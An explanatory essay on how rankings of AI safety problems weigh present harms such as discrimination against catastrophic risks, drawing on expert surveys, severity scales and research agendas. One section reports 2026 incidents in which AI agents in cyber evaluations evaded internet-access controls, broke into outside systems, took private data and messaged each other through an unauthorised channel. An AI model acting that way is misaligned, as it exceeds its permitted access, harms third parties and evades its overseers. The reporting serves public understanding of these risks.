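# How rankings of AI safety problems weigh present harms against catastrophic risks

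## Present harms, catastrophic risks and what a ranking does with them

People who fund, regulate or carry out research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) cannot work on every problem at once, so they rank them. A single list may include discrimination by automated decision systems, fraud with AI-generated content, AI systems that help people build weapons, and the possible loss of human control over advanced systems. Researchers, funders and governments disagree about which of these should come first.

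Suppose a foundation has money left for one project. It can pay a team to audit the software a welfare office uses to decide who receives benefits, because the software seems to reject some groups of applicants more often than it should. Or it can pay a team to develop tests that show when an advanced AI model is deceiving its evaluators. The audit would help people the foundation could find and interview. The deception tests may help nobody, or they may help prevent a disaster. Whoever chooses is weighing wrongly refused benefits against a small change in the chance of a catastrophe, even if they don't think of it that way.

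### Two kinds of harm and three contrasts

Present harms are harms that deployed AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, privacy loss, fraud and false information. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale. Each study or law sets its own threshold for that scale, so figures from two studies may not describe the same thing. Existential risk is narrower, covering only the chance of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

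This division combines three contrasts: whether a harm is happening now or would come later, whether it is certain or uncertain, and whether its scale is limited or vast. These contrasts often coincide. The benefit software makes its mistakes now, an auditor can demonstrate them, and they affect a limited number of people, while a takeover by AI systems would come later, if at all, and would affect everyone. But some harms don't fit this pattern. If a government plans to switch on a benefit system with a known fault in two years' time, the harm is in the future but is nearly certain and limited. False information is circulating today, but its effect on any particular election is hard to establish. Many critics of the AI industry regard the concentration of power in a few companies as a substantial harm that is already under way.

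Two people who both put present harms first may do so for different reasons. One distrusts speculative estimates, and would change her mind if there were good evidence that models deceive their evaluators. The other thinks that people who are suffering today should be helped first, so the same evidence would not change his view.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 independent experts, instead groups risks by cause. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, its categories are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Each category contains harms of very different sizes. Malfunctions, for instance, include both ordinary unreliability and possible loss of control.

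Misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do harm, also ranges from present harms to catastrophic risks. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* lists scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent under malicious use, and IISD's summary puts biological and chemical risks under the same heading. A funder who prioritizes "misuse" has therefore not said whether the money should go to helping fraud victims or to restricting access to weapons knowledge.

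### The agent incidents of 2026

Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot correct, is usually classed as a catastrophic risk. In *What Is AI Safety?*, for example, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) list harms from autonomous AI as "catastrophic", together with large-scale terrorism and war between states. In the summer of 2026, some loss of control moved into the category of present harms.

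OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, got round controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal tests of the models' hacking skills in July 2026. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They were looking for solutions to the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and spoke of dangerous actions "that no human directed".

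On 30 July Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that it had searched its own records and found similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, it emerged in September that an OpenAI agent had also hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research.

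Whether the Hugging Face break-in was loss of control depends on how strictly one reads the words "cannot correct". OpenAI eventually stopped the agents, but they had been leaving each other messages through an unauthorised channel since May. One internal team noticed some of this late that month, and the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what it meant. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July. "Limited and temporary loss of control" seems a fair description. The damage reached outsiders, but counting it as a present harm requires a broad reading of "deployed" in the definition, since the model chiefly responsible was for internal research and OpenAI had never released it.

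The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the Claude cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), describes the harm as "realized, not just potential". An AI system wrote that assessment and the OECD does not present it as its official view, so it is weaker evidence than the two companies' own admissions. The think tank IAPS judged in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face breach likely fell below the reporting thresholds of the frontier AI laws in California, Illinois and New York.

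Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, drew a much larger conclusion from the July breach. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes him warning that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a forecast, and the breach doesn't establish that figure. Still, his warning shows how one event can enter a ranking both as a present harm and as evidence of catastrophic risk. Someone who adds up damage already done will put the break-in well below ordinary online fraud, while someone who treats it as evidence about future systems will raise their estimate of the probability of a catastrophe and may put the problem near the top.

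### The steps of a ranking

A prioritizer is the person, panel, formula or AI system that produces a ranking. Ranking has seven steps, though people seldom do them one at a time or write them all down.

1. The list. Somebody decides which problems are up for comparison and how finely to divide them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, has a separate heading for loss of control in its chapter on risk assessment. Discrimination and fraud have none there, and would presumably come under the assessment of "downstream impact".
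2. The raters. Somebody chooses whose judgement counts.
3. The severity scale. This is a set of levels that treats different harms, such as deaths and financial losses, as equally bad.
4. The probabilities. The raters estimate how likely each harm is, and over what period. The size of a harm multiplied by its probability is its expected harm.
5. The weights. A weight is how much one unit of a given harm counts against one unit of another: a death against a lost home, say.
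6. The score. The prioritizer combines all this into one number for each problem, often with an estimate of tractability, which is how much a given amount of extra work would reduce the problem.
7. The order. The problems line up by score, and money or attention goes to those at the top.

The foundation's ranking depends on how it weighs deaths against wrongful refusals, as some invented figures show. Suppose the audit has a 90% chance of preventing 2,000 wrongful refusals, or 1,800 in expectation. Suppose also that the deception tests lower the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by one in 100,000, which prevents 10 deaths in expectation. The two projects rank equally if the foundation regards one death as equal to 180 wrongful refusals. If it regards one death as equal to 100, the tests are worth 1,000 refusals and the audit ranks higher. If it regards one death as equal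 to 500, the tests are worth 5,000 refusals and rank higher.

Facts can help a little with that number, such as how many refused applicants go hungry or lose their homes. But the foundation still has to decide how much those harms matter compared with a death. That is a value choice, and it would remain open even if everybody agreed on the facts.

A foundation that never writes down such a number still uses one. If it accepts the estimates above and funds the tests in order to prevent the most harm, it is acting as though a death outweighs at least 180 refusals. A panel that counts only deaths gives refused benefits a weight of zero, and anyone who considers only harms above a catastrophic threshold does the same to all smaller harms. A panel that rates harms "low", "medium" or "high" and averages the ratings as 1, 2 and 3 treats the step from medium to high as equal to the step from low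 to medium, quite possibly without discussing it.

### The public dispute

The dispute over these priorities came into full public view in 2023. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Three days later the DAIR Institute (2023) published a reply. "Stochastic Parrots", as a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models is known, had the same authors. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as ways to tell synthetic media from real, but rejected its concern with "imagined" digital minds at the expense of harms already happening: exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. They also wanted those most affected, including gig workers and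 the people who filter the output of AI systems, to have a say, which in terms of the steps above is a demand about the raters.

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, complained that the letter "asserts a set of priorities" that suited the institute's supporters. Her complaint is close to the point about unstated weights, that a text can put one problem ahead of another without comparing them.

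The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It compares extinction with other catastrophes but does not mention present harms. However, the organisation said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that dealing with the harms people around the world already feel is crucial.

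Critics replied within a day. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on fast.ai, argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It adds that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. The journal *Nature* then ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

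In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Matthew Connelly, its director at the time, objected to the editorial. They pointed out that people can worry about two things at once, and that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They recalled the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned of faulty seals. NASA's management had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers thought the real risk was about one in 100. Price and Connelly suggested commercial aviation's record, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species.

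The comparison is loose because it is unclear whether one "flight" for AI would be a model, a year, or the entire technology. The rule is still a sound way to decide when a risk may drop off the list, and *Nature* had given no estimate low enough for that. But it does not rank the risks that remain, so someone can accept the rule and still fund the benefit audit first.

Brauner and Chan took a middle position early on. In August 2023, they argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that taking catastrophe seriously was no reason to stop talking about present harms.

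By the autumn of 2026, the AI safety debate had more than two camps. The agent incidents had alarmed many people, and on 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Texas Public Radio's guide to the factions that month, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes two that put catastrophic risk first. "Safetyists" do research and call publicly for regulation. Effective altruists try to do the most good over the long term and, according to the guide, provide much of the funding. The AI ethics camp, in which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru is a leading voice, prioritizes the harms that AI already causes, including biased hiring software, surveillance and the exploitation of workers.

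The remaining groups don't fit the division well. Effective accelerationists and the "tech right" play down both kinds of harm and want faster development. Those who see "AI as a normal technology" reject both utopian and dystopian accounts. On the populist right, Steve Bannon and others worry about jobs, child safety and the power of technology companies. But in September Bannon appeared beside the socialist senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a permanent ban on AI more intelligent than humans in all domains. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown, but the danger he ranks highest, according to TVW, is "capture and centralized control of AI", which would not be a limited harm.

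### What "AI safety" covers

Part of the disagreement is about what "AI safety" means. If it means preventing catastrophes, an audit of benefit software does not count as AI safety and is left out of the ranking. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this definition the Catastrophic Conception and show how common it is. They cite a study of the field that describes its members as interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events", and an influential technical paper that defines safety research with an emphasis on long-term and extreme risks.

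The founders of the AI Alignment Forum, a website for researchers, justified the narrower definition by saying that powerful AI systems with the wrong goals may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early organisation in the field, argued that the research should start early because systems whose assigned objectives miss what humans really want will probably have incentives that conflict catastrophically with it.

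Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broader definition, the Safety Conception, under which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as safety research. They ask which definition better explains why the field's topics belong together, and which would lead to less harm. They have a strong case on the first question. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods are much the same for large and small harms. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of its training data. Many catastrophic scenarios, such as the permanent loss of political power through the erosion of democracy, are larger versions of harms that other researchers already study.

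Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the narrow definition automatically sidelines useful work on reducing harm. Researchers who improve a present system have to claim that the result will carry over to future ones, and mostly those who already accept the catastrophic view will bother to do so. They argue that the definition could also let companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. They want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders to consider projects that do not mention catastrophe.

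An obvious objection to the Safety Conception is that work on catastrophes would lose its priority. Its proponents answer that such work would lose only its automatic priority, and would still rank first if it reduced more harm than the alternatives, which they suspect it does not. But this assumes that the community can judge fairly well how much harm each project would prevent. If people tend to neglect dangers that have never occurred, reserving a field for those dangers might work better than making them compete with other problems. The rule "reduce the most harm" also doesn't specify how to weigh different harms, so a funder who counts extinction as vastly worse than anything else could adopt the Safety Conception and go on funding exactly what the Catastrophic Conception recommended.

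Even the broad definition leaves out some concerns. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that questions about legitimate power do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, and that proposals for accountability aim mainly at justice for people who have been harmed. Both concerns arise at the benefit office, where an applicant may be owed an explanation, and someone to answer for the decision, even if the software was correct to refuse her.

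## Which problems get on the list and who rates them

The people who compile the list and choose the raters partly determine how much weight each problem gets, before anyone gives a score. A May 2025 survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) makes this unusually easy to follow, because it reports the number of raters behind every score and lists the areas that got no score.

### 105 research areas and 53 raters

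In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) wanted to tell funders which technical research on the "reliability and security" of AI would reduce severe harm most for each extra dollar. They drew their first list largely from a 2024 overview of open problems in the safety of large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. About 15 experts then suggested additions, cuts and rewordings. The researchers used their own judgement to choose among these suggestions, and they acknowledge that this may have introduced bias. The final list had 105 research areas in 20 categories. It covered much more than catastrophic risk: fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability each had a category, as did AI agents, cybersecurity and hardware protection.

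Most of the raters had written some of the same literature. The authors had cited a few publications as examples for each area, and they invited the people who wrote them. They also invited people they found through further reading or colleagues' suggestions, and they wrote to 45 more researchers when some categories got few answers. Altogether they invited 515 people, and 53 of them (about one in ten) rated at least one area. Of the 43 who described their background, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science and 7% in public policy or governance.

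Respondents picked one or more categories that matched their expertise, then rated the areas in those categories on two five-point scales, skipping any they did not know well. For importance, they rated how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage). For tractability, they rated how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The authors multiplied the average importance and tractability ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

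These are the six areas that O'Brien and colleagues ranked highest, followed by the two highest-ranked areas that deal with values. The number of raters is in brackets.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
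| 3 | Tests of whether models deceive, scheme, persuade people or recognise their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Automated tools for overseeing LLM agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking and cyber-defence abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |
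| 19 | Accommodating several value systems at once | 4.00 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 16.00 |

Three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area. If one of them had answered 3 instead of 5, the area's score would have dropped from 21.25 to about 18.4 and it would have ranked sixth. The same change by one of the 16 people who rated the search for hidden abilities would have lowered that area's score by about half a point. Those 16 raters also largely agreed with each other, so the area's place near the top is better supported than the top-ranked area's first place.

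The authors call the results directional and ask readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many. They also report that respondents proposed 16 research directions missing from the list.

### The areas without a score

O'Brien and colleagues excluded any area with fewer than three ratings on either question, which removed 29 of the 105 areas. They lost every area on fairness (six), ethics (five), privacy (five) and accountability (four). These 20 areas included detecting bias, auditing AI systems, tracing AI-generated content to its source, and preventing AI from concentrating power.

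Of the other nine, four concern systems other than language models, such as robots, and four concern how language models learn, reason and improve with size. The last is testing how well AI systems can do AI research, which matters a lot to people who worry about loss of control. So most of the gaps, but not all, are on one side of the dispute.

These areas got no usable rating, which is different from a low one. Research on the mathematics of how training finds good solutions is at the bottom of the table, with a promise score of 4.67, because the three people who considered it gave it poor marks. Bias detection has no score because too few people considered it, so we can't tell from the survey where it would have ranked. An area with two raters was left out of the ranking, although the top-ranked area had only three.

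People who use the results can easily miss that 29 areas have no score. The abstract of a conference version, *Expert Survey: AI Safety & Security Research Priorities*, describes 53 "diverse experts", a "comprehensive taxonomy" of research directions, and rankings that may support decisions about where to put resources. It doesn't mention the unscored areas, so a funder who read only the abstract could reasonably conclude that experts had compared fairness with weapons tests and preferred the tests.

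There is limited evidence about how the missing areas might have ranked. A separate category covered the choice of values for AI systems and ways to build them in, and all five of its areas got enough ratings to be ranked. They came 10th, 19th, 21st, 30th and 37th out of 76, all in the top half. Each had only four raters, quite possibly the same four people, who had chosen the category themselves. Still, these results count against the assumption that technical experts would have given ethical topics low ratings.

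One of the five, the work on accommodating several value systems (pluralistic value alignment), arguably belonged on the report's shortlist of the 15 "most promising" areas. The report says that each area on the shortlist averages at least 4 on both questions, but two fall short on tractability, with 3.86 and 3.50. In the full results, exactly 15 areas meet the threshold. The shortlist omits two of them, including pluralistic value alignment, so a funder who reads only the shortlist will not see it.

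### Why the present harms went missing

The survey's supply of raters, its harm threshold and its restriction to technical research could each have put present harms at a disadvantage. These features have different effects and would need different remedies.

A shortage of raters is the only direct explanation for the blanks, because an area was left out when too few people rated it, whatever scores they gave. O'Brien and colleagues say they spread their invitations fairly evenly across the categories but received uneven replies. They suggest that the large share of machine-learning academics may have tilted the answers towards topics popular in that field, leaving views on privacy and fairness underrepresented. They also mention network bias, in which people connected to the organisers or to each other are more likely to respond.

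Nobody knows why so few people rated fairness. The survey's first page described its focus as severe harm and gave the threshold, so some fairness researchers may have decided it was not meant for them. Respondents were also asked to choose areas "of interest" that fitted their expertise, and experts who thought fairness unimportant were unlikely to choose it. A missing rating may therefore be slight evidence that the respondent thought fairness unimportant. But a lack of interest among 53 people, most of them from machine learning, is much weaker evidence than low ratings from people who know the work.

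Self-selection can also raise the scores of the areas that remain. People tend to work on problems they think matter, and these respondents were rating such problems in a survey meant to guide funding. The authors asked people to stay within their expertise so that any such bias would at least be similar across areas, but could not check whether they did because the survey was anonymous. They report that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or more on both questions. They treat this as a strong signal for funders, but the result would probably be much the same if everybody thought well of their own field.

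The harm threshold affects the scores rather than the blanks. For example, the foundation's audit of benefit software could prevent 2,000 wrongful refusals. If each refusal costs a household $5,000, the damage comes to $10 million, a thousandth of the survey's threshold. A rater who considers the audit vital should still give it a low mark for importance if she answers the question as written. The threshold also counts a violation of someone's rights only if it causes deaths or financial loss. And it treats 100 deaths as equivalent to $10 billion in damage. A 2026 Delphi study made this sort of comparison with a full severity scale.

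Research on general methods for detecting bias would score higher than a single audit, because welfare offices, hospitals and banks could all use the methods. The question doesn't say whether the deaths or losses must come from one event or can add up over many small ones, and whether the research meets the threshold depends on which is meant. Fraud losses, for example, could pass $10 billion if all victims are counted together, but probably wouldn't if each scam is counted separately. Two raters with the same beliefs about fraud could therefore give opposite answers.

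The threshold disadvantages catastrophic risk at the top of the scale. A researcher who expects her field to prevent an accident as large as a plane crash can tick "strongly agree", the highest mark, and so can a colleague who expects his to prevent human extinction. A very large weight on existential risk would therefore barely show in the survey results.

The authors restricted the list to technical research earlier, when they compiled it. They deliberately left out governance, policy and the study of how AI and society affect each other. This excluded proposals on both sides of the dispute, such as a legal right to appeal against an automated decision and an international treaty on dangerous models. The authors argue that the restriction let them examine one kind of work in detail, and suggest that later surveys could cover the rest.

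Even so, the restriction probably matters more for present harms, because solving them often depends on something other than more research. Contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which came out of an international meeting on AI safety, judge that the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse material and other abusive images is comparatively mature. They say the main obstacle is getting developers to adopt common standards and safeguards that others can't easily remove, and that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. A list of research topics may rightly rank such a problem low, since another paper would help little, but it would be a mistake to read that rank as a measure of how much harm the problem causes.

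Repeating the survey with the same threshold and more fairness researchers would fill the blanks, though perhaps with low scores. Removing the threshold but surveying the same 53 people would leave most of the blanks unfilled. Neither change would produce a rating for the benefit applicant's right to an explanation, because the list doesn't include legal remedies.

### How the list is divided

Dividing a list of problems differently can change their ranking even if the raters and their opinions stay the same. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) compiled existing lists into a database based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The team sorted the 1,725 entries in its March 2026 edition, drawn from 74 published frameworks, into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

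The database is a reference work and does not rank anything. Other ways of dividing it would have been equally sensible. The discrimination and toxicity domain has three subdomains: unfair discrimination, exposure to toxic content, and systems that work less well for some groups than for others, while cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm share a single subdomain.

In a hypothetical poll, 100 people each choose the problem they consider most serious from headings like these. "Discrimination and toxicity" gets 40 votes, "cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm" gets 35, and "false information" gets 25. The organisers then replace "discrimination and toxicity" with its three subdomains, and although nobody changes their mind, its 40 votes split into 16, 14 and 10. "Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm" now comes first, "false information" comes second, and the largest of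 the three subdomains comes third.

This is vote-splitting, as in elections where two similar candidates divide their supporters. It happens because each person has only one vote. If people instead rate every heading out of five, as in the IAPS survey, dividing a problem into several headings can have the opposite effect. Similar problems tend to get similar ratings and rank close together, so a problem listed under three headings may take three of the top ten places. A funder who supports everything in the top ten would then fund that problem three times.

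Something like this seems to have happened in the IAPS results. Tests of hacking and cyber-defence abilities came fifth, and an area on quantifying cyber threats from advanced AI came ninth. The survey puts them in different categories, but both involve evaluating what AI models can contribute to cyberattacks. O'Brien and colleagues stress that six of the top ten areas centre on evaluating dangerous capabilities. If the survey had grouped all such evaluations under one heading, they would have taken one place in the top ten instead of six. That place would presumably still have been high, so the results would still have shown that raters valued these evaluations.

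Raters had to judge an area's importance by imagining that researchers had solved its main problems and estimating how much risk would disappear. Solving all of hardware security would remove more risk than solving tamper-evident seals alone, so dividing a field into narrow areas may lower its marks.

Labels can also mislead. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" may mean protection against a model leaking its training data or freedom from government surveillance, and they put the two in different domains. The privacy areas in the IAPS list cover leaks, inferring personal facts from harmless-looking data, and encryption, so an expert who considers mass surveillance the gravest threat to privacy would have found little there to rate.

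Counting how often a risk appears on other people's lists doesn't help either. Only 7% of the frameworks in the MIT database mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems themselves. Slattery and colleagues take such low figures as a sign that future lists may need to cover more. The IAPS raters placed all six areas on interacting systems among the top 18, whereas ranking by frequency would have put them close to the bottom.

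Before publishing a ranking, its producers can easily check how much it depends on the headings by merging a few, splitting a few others, and seeing which places change. Readers can learn little about a problem from a place that depends on the headings.

### An agenda that does not rank

One response to these difficulties is to publish priorities without ranking them, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) does. It came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers, AI developers and officials. A planning committee that included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell drafted it from existing research agendas. Participants commented on the draft, and the committee revised it over several rounds until it reflected points of broad agreement.

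The document groups technical research by purpose: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. It gives no scores, and it covers present harms and catastrophic risks in the same chapter. A passage on field tests lists deepfakes, inequality, privacy and mental health among the effects researchers should measure, and another part of the chapter deals with loss of control.

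It would have been hard to agree on a ranking. The document reports that some experts consider loss of control implausible in the next several years, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest probability but want to prepare because it would be so severe. People who disagree that much about the probability can still agree that better tests for loss of control would be useful, but they can't easily agree on whether those tests should come before work on privacy.

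The 2026 edition moves a little closer to a ranking. It adds a fourth group, on making society more resilient when prevention fails, and sets out priorities for seven policy areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety and image-based abuse, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, models that anyone can download, and loss of control. The summary also names three research priorities as "critical" after the past year's events: preventing and withstanding misuse, making downloadable models safer, and testing and controlling systems that resist oversight. The first covers sexual images made without consent as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it combines a present harm with catastrophic risks without ranking them.

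The authors still made choices, such as giving mental health a policy area but not discrimination, and counting only three priorities as critical. The two editions also exclude policy research, as the IAPS survey does, and concentrate on general-purpose AI, which leaves out systems built for one task, such as self-driving cars. The welfare office's software would be left out too, unless it runs on a general-purpose model. The foundation's audit would then be missing from the agenda because of the agenda's scope, without having been ranked below other work.

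O'Brien and colleagues wrote their survey partly because overviews like the Singapore documents do not rank problems. Without a ranking, they argue, funders and newcomers may follow the best-known laboratories and current fashions, and neglect less visible work that would do more good. This is a fair objection to the Singapore documents, which offer little help to a foundation with money for one project. But a ranking can reproduce the same fashions if its raters come from the best-known fields, and the survey's missing scores suggest that this happened to some extent. For a funder comparing deception tests with privacy research, the survey gives a score for the tests but none for privacy research.

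## How deaths, financial losses and violated rights are put on one scale

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, asked 272 experts about 24 risks. Of these, 106 rated loss of privacy, 100 rated discrimination and 120 rated dangerous AI capabilities. To compare the answers, the researchers had to decide how much lost money is as bad as a death, and how bad either is compared with a rigged election. Every severity scale implies comparisons like these, even if its designers never work them out.

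### Three rounds and 100 points

The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous ones. Saeri and colleagues ran the rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Between rounds, the researchers showed the panel charts of the answers and the experts' written comments. The 24 risks are the subdomains of the MIT database. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

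For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They had to judge how likely each level was "to occur" over the next five years, according to a results page from MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. An expert who put 10 points on "catastrophic" was giving it a 10% probability. The severity score is the average of the levels, numbered from 1 to 5 and weighted by the points.

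Each expert did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short and accept that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

The survey did not count harm after September 2030. The researchers wanted a period short enough for experts to draw on visible trends and long enough to include sudden advances. This is a reasonable compromise, but it gives less weight to slower dangers. One panellist, for example, thought that catastrophic decisions about the rights and welfare of AI systems were reasonably likely in the 2030s.

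### What the five levels equate

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, lists the scale's ten areas of harm. Five are infrastructure damage, property damage, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, and violations of human and civil rights. This table shows the other five, with slightly shortened wording.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Democratic norms | Privacy |
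|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to noticeable bias | At most slight irregularities or limited misinformation | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
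| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance |
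| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

Harms in the same row count as equally bad. In the bottom row, a million deaths equal a loss of $100 billion or the collapse of democracy around the world. Election interference and systemic discrimination are "minor" harms, on the same level as a loss of $10,000. Apartheid-like conditions are on the same level as a loss of $100 million.

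Saeri and colleagues adapted their scale from two earlier sources. Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase published the first, the AI Harm Framework, in 2023 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It helps analysts classify the harm in reports of AI incidents, and it separates tangible harms, such as injuries and lost money, from intangible ones, such as violated rights. The second source was a set of severity scales by Simon Mylius, a co-author of the Delphi study. Ranking risks, unlike classifying incidents, requires comparing harms as different as deaths and rights violations, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this involved many difficult judgements.

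The scale's thresholds imply a dollar value for each death. "Substantial" harm starts at one casualty or $1 million, and "severe" harm at about 100 deaths or $100 million, so both imply $1 million per death. "Catastrophic" harm starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies only $100,000 per death. The IAPS survey's threshold for severe harm is 100 deaths or $10 billion, which implies $100 million per death, 1,000 times the value implied by the scale's catastrophic threshold.

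These differences are large enough to reverse the foundation's choice between the benefit audit and the deception tests. If a wrongful refusal costs a household $5,000, the audit's 1,800 prevented refusals are worth $9 million. The tests prevent 10 deaths in expectation. At $100,000 per death they are worth $1 million, far less than the audit. At $1 million per death they are worth $10 million, slightly more than the audit, and at $100 million they are worth $1 billion. Nobody designed either threshold to price single deaths, and a wrongful refusal does more damage than the missing money. Still, a foundation that adopted one of these rates would largely have chosen between the projects before looking at them.

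Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not match from one column to the next. They suggest that "authoritarian lock-in", meaning authoritarian rule that nobody can end, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, the scale gives too little weight to the concentration of power. They propose a separate Delphi study to agree on a better scale, which would probably remove some of the odder equivalences. But deciding how many deaths are as bad as the loss of democracy is a value judgment, and expertise in AI gives nobody special authority to make it.

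The top level, "catastrophic", has no upper limit, like the highest mark in the IAPS survey. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, yet it gets the same rating as a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion.

### The threshold of $100 billion

In the first version of the scale, catastrophic financial loss started at $10 billion. Six experts who tested this version, describing their reasoning as they went, found the threshold too low compared with the other levels. Estimates of the damage from cybercrime already exceeded it, and research on global catastrophes tends to use a threshold of $100 billion or more. Saeri and colleagues therefore raised the threshold to $100 billion. They left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion now fits no level. One panellist, writing about unemployment, asked which category to choose for losses in that gap.

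The old threshold implied $10,000 per death, so the change made the scale more consistent. Existing cybercrime losses are a less convincing reason to raise the threshold. If a loss of $10 billion were as bad as everything else in the "catastrophic" row, cybercrime would already be a catastrophe. Raising a threshold because current losses exceed it makes it harder for present harms to reach the top level, however important they are.

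Present harms could count as catastrophic, depending on how experts added them up. In comments on fraud, cyberattacks and false information, experts (perhaps only one) mentioned a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. The comments also said that AI-assisted scams and cyberattacks had already passed it. An expert who looked for a single disaster costing $100 billion would have rated fraud much lower, even with the same estimate of how much criminals steal.

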